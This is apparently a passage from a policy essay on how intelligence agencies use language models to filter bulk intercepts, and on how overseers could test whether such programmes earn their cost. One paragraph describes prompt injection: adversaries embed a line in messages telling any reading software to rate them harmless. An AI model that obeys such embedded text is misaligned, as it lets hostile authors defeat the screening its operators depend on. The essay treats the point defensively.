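But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law dates from a time when analysis took a lot of labor. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. Lawmakers who tolerated that could assume that nobody would have time to piece together the lives of 300 million people from these records, but a model would make it practical. Anthropic's refusal therefore ruled out a use that Congress had not prohibited.

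A supplier's refusal, however, offers little protection. After OpenAI denied Unit 8200 direct access to its model, the unit built its own. The Pentagon can go to another company or run a model with public weights. Lin's ruling protects a company that refuses, but it does not settle what the government may do with another supplier's products.

### Errors that repeat, and staff who stop checking

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker who had posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". According to the newspaper *Haaretz*, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him within hours.

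A human translator who misread the phrase would have affected only the messages he translated, but a model makes the same mistake wherever the phrase occurs. If it occurs in one call in 10,000, a system that transcribes five million calls a day produces 500 false threats daily, and because they are all of the same kind, they seem to confirm one another.

Average accuracy hides such errors. A system might wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary messages, but 20 per cent of those in a dialect that makes up 2 per cent of the traffic. Its overall false-alarm rate would be only 0.5 per cent, but four fifths of the wrong flags would fall on speakers of that dialect.

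Because a model repeats the same error, a single correction fixes every later case. But to find the people the model has already misjudged, the agency must run the corrected version over the old messages. Although deleting messages promptly protects privacy, it makes this check impossible.

Human review is the usual safeguard, but reviewers tend to check less carefully when a machine is mostly right. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to armed groups, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told the magazine that staff often approved a name after about 20 seconds, mainly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. At that rate, about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. The army denied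 using any system that identifies terrorists and said its tools only assist analysts. The officers spoke anonymously, but their account fits what research on automation has found in cockpits and control rooms.

A more accurate model can even let more errors through, because analysts may check its flags less carefully. If half of 1,000 flags are wrong, analysts who know this might catch 95 per cent of the errors and miss 25. If a better model gets only 50 of 1,000 flags wrong, but analysts trust it more and catch only 30 per cent of the errors, they miss 35. Airports deal with this problem by inserting false images of weapons into the scans of real bags. An agency could likewise mix known errors into its analysts' queues.

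### Adversaries who avoid the filter, or flood it

People who know that a model scans their messages can use encryption, send couriers or disguise their plans as talk about weddings. They have trouble learning which disguises work, because the agency does not tell them what it flagged. Open-weight models make this easier, since a group can run its messages through several of them and rewrite any that they flag. The agency's own model may behave differently, but it may well miss the same disguises.

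Flooding an agency with fake messages is cheaper still. A hostile service could have a small model write 10,000 plausible messages about an imaginary plot for 40 cents, at 100 tokens each and $0.40 per million tokens. If a tenth of them got through the agency's filters and each took an analyst 15 minutes, the work would take 31 working days and cost about $31,000. The real cost ratio would be less extreme, because the sender also needs accounts that look genuine and the agency can group similar messages and discard them together. But the BND's 37 million hits in 2010 came largely from spammers who were not trying to mislead it.

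Unlike a keyword list, a language model may also follow instructions contained in the messages it reads. Someone might add a line telling any software that reads the text to rate it as harmless. Developers train models to ignore such lines, with imperfect success, and an agency that constantly receives hostile text has to expect them.

### Controls built into the store

The National Academies committee recommended that software as well as staff enforce the rules on using bulk data. In the system it described, the data sit in an isolated store that analysts can reach only through a gateway. The gateway refuses any query that breaks the rules, for example one whose seed has no approval on file or one that extends a chain beyond two hops. Every query goes into a log, which other software searches for signs of misuse, such as an employee repeatedly looking up a number unconnected to any case.

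The committee thought automated controls could also be more transparent than manual ones, because outsiders could inspect the software without seeing the data. The NSA's phone-records programme shows why such controls are needed. The agency never properly designed its systems to follow the court's rules, and analysts had to remember restrictions that a gateway could have enforced.

Auditing is also a much easier search problem than finding terrorists. An auditing program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 164,682 American-linked terms that NSA analysts ran in 2018 would raise about 1,650 false alarms a year, or seven per working day, and a small compliance team could check them all. If software agents start writing the queries and run a thousand times as many, the same program would raise about 1.6 million false alarms a year.

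Limits on queries protect people less well when a model reads the messages. With contact chaining, the number of seeds gives a rough idea of how far an agency's searches reach. With a model, an analyst can cover everybody in the store with one query, by asking for anyone who might be planning an attack. A gateway could limit how many people's messages a model may process, or how many names leave the store each day, but someone would have to choose the limit, and a government that wants more can change it. A log also can't show whether an analyst entered the true reason for a query.

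Isolation also fails once an agency trains a model on what it has stored, as Unit 8200 did with civilians' phone calls. Language models can reproduce passages from their training text, including names and numbers. An agency that deletes the calls on schedule but keeps using the model therefore still holds some of what people said. Nobody can reliably search the model for that material or erase one person's words from it.

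## How to test whether a programme or a model earns its cost

An overseer with security clearance can see case files, query logs and the messages a filter rejected, which outside critics cannot. But most official reviews have relied on cases that the agencies picked, and the agencies do not routinely measure what they would lose without a programme.

### What the agencies measure now

In July 2014 the American oversight board, PCLOB, recommended that the government develop a "comprehensive methodology" for judging the value of its counterterrorism programmes. Without one, the board argued, policymakers and courts cannot weigh a programme's value against its intrusion on privacy. Early in 2015 the board rated the recommendation "not implemented", according to Techdirt's *Privacy Board Says NSA Doesn't Know How Effective Its Collection Programs Are*. A year later it changed the rating to "being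 implemented", because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, had promised a paper on its methods.

ODNI's *Processes for Assessing the Efficacy and Value of Intelligence Programs* (2016) has about three pages of substance. Officials count the reports each collection system produces and how often other intelligence products cite them. They also give experts on a topic an imaginary budget, such as 1,000 coins, to divide among the systems that cover it. Policymakers regularly review signals intelligence targets. If they doubt the value of collection on an issue, they receive monthly summaries of the reporting and advise whether to continue, adjust or stop. The office was also considering prediction markets, on the theory that the analysts who forecast best may be relying on the best intelligence.

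Dividing 1,000 coins among systems forces experts to choose between them, which a simple questionnaire does not. But the coins always add up to 1,000, even if no system is worth its budget. An expert might also give 300 coins each to two systems that supply the same phone numbers, although closing either one would lose nothing. The main gap, which emptywheel's *I Con the Record Rolls Out Its 3-Page Intel Collection Efficacy Process* (2016) identified, is that officials never ask whether less intrusive methods could get the same information. That question did more than any other to discredit the collection of phone records.

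Progress since then has been slow. In 2022 the agencies told the board's staff that they still used the 2016 method, according to PCLOB's *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022). The staff also learned of unpublished changes, and urged ODNI to publish them and to assess every programme, including those that are hard to quantify. The board's majority was still dissatisfied when it next reviewed Section 702, according to Lawfare's *Intelligence Surveillance & Privacy*. The most prominent public measure is still a count of citations. Section 702 information appeared in 59 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2022 and 63 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026).

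The National Academies committee was asked for criteria for comparing bulk with targeted collection, such as cost and response time, but its terms of reference barred it from judging the value of signals intelligence. A better test would at least fit into the existing American intelligence budget cycle, which covers all 18 agencies and includes an evaluation phase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Evaluation (IPPBE) Process*.

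### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose an agency asks for $40 million a year to keep intercepting a group of foreign cables in bulk and to have a language model rank the messages. An overseer could test the request as follows.

| Step | Choice to make | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the alternative | Which results count, and what the agency would do instead | The claim is vague, or the alternative is to do nothing | Nobody can name a result that would count against the programme |
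| Tag every lead | Which outcomes to record | Investigators leave the outcome blank | Many closed leads have no result |
| Draw cases at random | How many cases, and who judges them | Reviewers mean different things by "useful" | Two reviewers pick different cases |
| Replay old cases with targeted data only | Which cases, and what a targeted store would have held | Analysts remember how a case ended | They solve it faster than the original investigators did |
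| Run the model beside the existing filter | Which test messages, and for how long | Planted messages are easier than real ones | The model catches far more planted messages than real ones |
| Total the costs | Whose costs to include | Some costs fall on another agency | The total omits investigators' time |
| Fix the result that ends the programme | The threshold and the date | Officials change the measure afterwards | A new definition of success appears after the results |

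A testable claim for the programme is that, in the 80 kidnappings and suspected plots the agency works on each year, bulk data helps it find a crucial person or phone in time more often than targeted collection would. "The programme contributes to counterterrorism" is not testable, because one confirming detail a year would satisfy it. The programme should be compared with the best cheaper option, which here is targeted collection on the same cables plus requests to phone companies, for $15 million. For the model, the right comparison is the agency's current keyword filter or a cheaper model, not analysts reading everything.

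Tagging means giving each lead a code number that stays with it until the case closes. Before reading the agency's analysis, the investigator searches their own files for the phone number and records what was already there. The FBI's study of Stellar Wind never measured this overlap. The code also avoids that programme's problem with secrecy, since only the overseer needs to know which source each code stands for. Software can keep a lead open until someone enters an outcome, because missing outcomes left the true success rate of Stellar Wind's tips uncertain.

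### Random cases and chosen ones

If the programme produces 2,000 leads a year, reviewers might draw 200 at random and find that six changed what an investigator did. That is 3 per cent, but with so few cases the true share could be between about 1 and 6 per cent, or 22 to 128 leads a year. The agency should also put forward its best cases, because a sample of one lead in ten has only a 10 per cent chance of including any given major success. The overseer should report these separately, as examples of the most the programme can achieve, and use only the random sample to estimate how often it works.

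American agencies already use random samples to grade their written analysis. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how two graders score each report separately from 0 to 3, then agree on a grade, which a third person reviews. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, the graders come from a different division from the people who wrote the report. Agencies could adapt this system to judge leads, but it has a serious gap, because the central graders assess sourcing, logic and clarity but leave out accuracy, which is too hard to determine.

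Graders can also seem to agree more than they do. If two graders each pick 5 per cent of the leads as useful at random, they will still agree on about 90 per cent of all leads, because both reject most of them. The overseer should look only at the leads that at least one grader called useful and count how many of those both picked.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, tried a look-back of this kind in 1951, when it reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. It judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that some of the wording had been vague enough to allow a wide margin of error. They also noted that the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. Sampling an agency's reports cannot reveal such failures, because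 there is no report to sample.

### Replaying a case without the bulk data

A replay gives two teams of analysts the same past case. One team can search everything the agency held at the time, and the other sees only what targeted collection would have captured, plus the records phone companies would still have kept. Both receive the evidence in the order it arrived, and an overseer notes when each team finds the crucial person or phone. The overseer should choose cases by what happened, such as a kidnapping or an arrest, and not by whether bulk data solved them. The overseer should also include some cases in which nothing happened, so that analysts cannot assume there is a plot to find.

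Building the targeted store is the most contentious part. An agency that had never had bulk data would probably have monitored more people, so a store built from the real agency's target list would make targeted collection look less effective than it would have been. The overseer could run the replay twice, once with the actual list and once with a longer one that a panel of analysts draws up without knowing the outcome.

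In a hypothetical set of 40 replays, both teams succeed in 22, neither does in eight, only the bulk team succeeds in eight, and only the targeted team in two. Bulk data add a net six successes, or 15 per cent of the cases. But if the two kinds of data were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11 per cent of the time. With twice as many cases and the same proportions, that figure falls to about 1 per cent. An agency with only a dozen suitable cases could learn a good deal about how its data help but could not measure how much.

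A language model makes replays cheaper, because the overseer can run it on the same case repeatedly. It also brings a new kind of hindsight, because a model trained on news articles published after a bombing may recognise the bomber's name. The test should therefore use cases that never became public, or that ended after the developers collected the training text. If the model does much better on famous cases than on secret ones, it probably learned the answers in training.

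### Running a new model beside the old filter

A live trial can avoid hindsight. Each day the old filter and the new model each choose 200 messages from the same traffic. Software merges the two lists and hides which system chose each message, and analysts judge them all. If 60 of the model's choices and 45 of the filter's are useful, and 40 useful messages are on both lists, the agency would gain 20 useful messages and lose five by switching to the model. Those five are worth examining, because if they are all in one dialect, the model has a weakness that the totals would not show.

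The overseer can add two kinds of test message. Planted messages are written by experts and work like the false weapons in airport scans. Held-out messages are real ones that proved important in the past and that the developers never used in training. Planted messages can cover threats that have not yet occurred, but their clues may be too obvious. The best check for this is to compare the model's results on the two kinds.

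### Costs and the stopping rule

The bulk programme costs $25 million a year more than its alternative. If it adds successes in 15 per cent of 80 cases, it adds 12 a year, at about $2.1 million each. Even with 80 replays, the plausible range is about four to 20 additional successes a year, which puts the cost of each between $1.2 million and about $7 million. The total should include less visible harms, such as theft and lost privacy, as well as the budget. Agencies find it easiest to leave out investigators' time, because it usually appears in another agency's budget.

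The overseer then has to decide what a success is worth. At $5 million each, the programme needs five additional successes a year, or ten in two years, to cover its extra cost. The overseer could close it if it achieves four or fewer in the first two years. If successes come at random intervals, a programme that averages the required five a year has a 3 per cent chance of failing this test, and one that averages one a year has a 95 per cent chance. A programme that averages half the required rate would pass more than half the time, so the overseer should repeat the test every two years.

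The rule needs a date and a threshold before the results arrive, because stopping is politically hard. In Roll Call's *Evaluate Intelligence Programs Before Deploying Them* (2015), Michael German, a former FBI agent, said that even after auditors identify a wasteful security programme, it is "all but impossible to end". Dempsey said this is because whoever ends it may be blamed for the next attack. He thought the United States might be the only country whose elected branches had publicly closed a bulk programme. Agreeing the rule in advance spreads the blame, and ministers who still kept a failing programme would have to explain why.

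Expiry dates in the law only partly test whether a programme earns its cost. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 because lawmakers could not agree on the terms of renewal (Guariglia, 2026, *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*), not because anyone had found its yield too low. If collection stops in March 2027, comparing the reporting before and after will be of little use unless the agencies have decided beforehand what to count.

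### Estimating what a filter missed

An overseer can measure precision by checking the messages a filter kept. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed messages are scattered among the rejected ones.

The obvious method is to read a random sample of the rejects, as MI5 could have done with the PRESTON material. If analysts read 3,000 and find nothing relevant, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.1 per cent of the rejects are relevant. If one reject in 1,000 were relevant, the chance of drawing 3,000 irrelevant ones in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the sample size.

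If analysts read 3,000 randomly chosen rejected messages and find nothing relevant, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.1 per cent of all the rejects are relevant. Among a billion rejects, that still allows for a million relevant messages. In the earlier example of three models filtering a billion messages a day, the first model kept 900 of the 1,000 useful messages and rejected the other 100. A sample of 3,000 rejects would probably include none of those 100, but it would probably also include no useful messages if the model had missed nearly all 1,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the 100, analysts would have to read 30 million rejects, which would take more than 5,000 working days at five seconds each.

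A stronger model could do most of that reading. At 100 tokens a message and $5 per million tokens, rereading 30 million rejects would cost $15,000. If the model wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have 30,000 messages to check, which would take about 1,000 hours at two minutes each. They would expect to find about three relevant messages, which would mean that the first model had missed between 20 and 290 that day and had a recall of between 76 and 98 per cent. This estimate would leave out any relevant message that the stronger model also rejected, such as a coded message that looks like small talk.

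Planted messages give a more exact estimate of recall, but only for the kinds of message that experts think to plant. If they hide 300 in the traffic and the filter keeps 270, its recall on messages of those kinds is between about 86 and 93 per cent.

Targets whom the police discover by other means provide the most realistic check. If informants and detective work expose 50 conspirators in a year, and the overseer finds that the filter had already flagged 20 of them, the filter's recall is about 40 per cent. If it flagged 40 genuine conspirators in all, the total number is probably about 100, including about 30 whom neither the filter nor the police have found. This calculation assumes that the filter and the police find people independently. Careless conspirators tend to be easy for both to find, so the filter's real recall is probably lower and the number of undiscovered conspirators higher.

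This check works even if the agency doesn't store everything it rejects. When the police arrest someone, they often seize a phone that still contains the suspect's messages. The overseer can run those messages through the version of the filter in use when they were sent. The agency would have to keep every old version, which costs little and intrudes on nobody. The method is slow, because a year may bring only a few dozen arrests, and it cannot show how the filter treats conspirators who are never caught.

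### The agencies' objections

The procedure needs an overseer with clearance but does not require publishing results, which officials argue would teach adversaries what the agencies can do. Officials have also resisted counting. In 2017 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that it was "infeasible" to count how many Americans' communications Section 702 picks up. He said analysts would have to research the identities of people who were not targets, which would divert critical staff. In 2022 PCLOB's staff replied that an estimate need not be exact to be valuable to Congress and the public. They pointed to a proposed method based on secure multiparty computation, a form of cryptography that lets organisations calculate a joint total without showing one another their records.

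The credibility of a secret test depends on who runs it. The American oversight board has five seats and needs three members to do official business, but it has had only one, Beth Williams, since President Trump forced out three Democrats in 2025. In April 2026 its staff issued a report praising Section 702, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of a single member.

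The staff argued that the FBI's reluctance to search the data for information about Americans could cause it to miss threats. An overseer could test this, because the FBI now makes far fewer such searches than it did in 2022. With a court's permission, reviewers could take 300 random national security cases that agents closed without a search, run the search that agents would once have made, and check whether the results would have changed the outcome. If no outcome would have changed, the rule of three implies that the missing searches would have mattered in no more than about 1 per cent of such cases.

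Another objection is that intelligence is a mosaic, in which each piece makes sense only beside the others. The oversight board accepted part of this in 2014, when it wrote that a programme's success may be impossible to judge from "what it produces in a vacuum". The replay largely meets the objection, because it removes one source and leaves the others in place. Overseers should also try removing two overlapping sources together, in case each matters only when the other is missing. The replay is worse at assessing a fragment that becomes useful years later. Reviewers can reopen a sample of old leads after five years, but any deadline will be too early for some, as the British reviewers found with their eight undecided assessments.

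The insurance argument is the hardest to answer. A programme may be worth its cost if it stops one catastrophe in 50 years, and a rule for ending programmes based on two years of results cannot allow for that. An overseer can still test whether the programme would detect a major plot. Volunteers could act one out, using new phones and the habits of real conspirators, while the analysts go about their normal work. If the programme detected none of 20 staged plots, it would probably detect fewer than 14 per cent of real ones like them. The test does not measure the chance of a catastrophe, so someone still has to decide how much to pay for protection against it.
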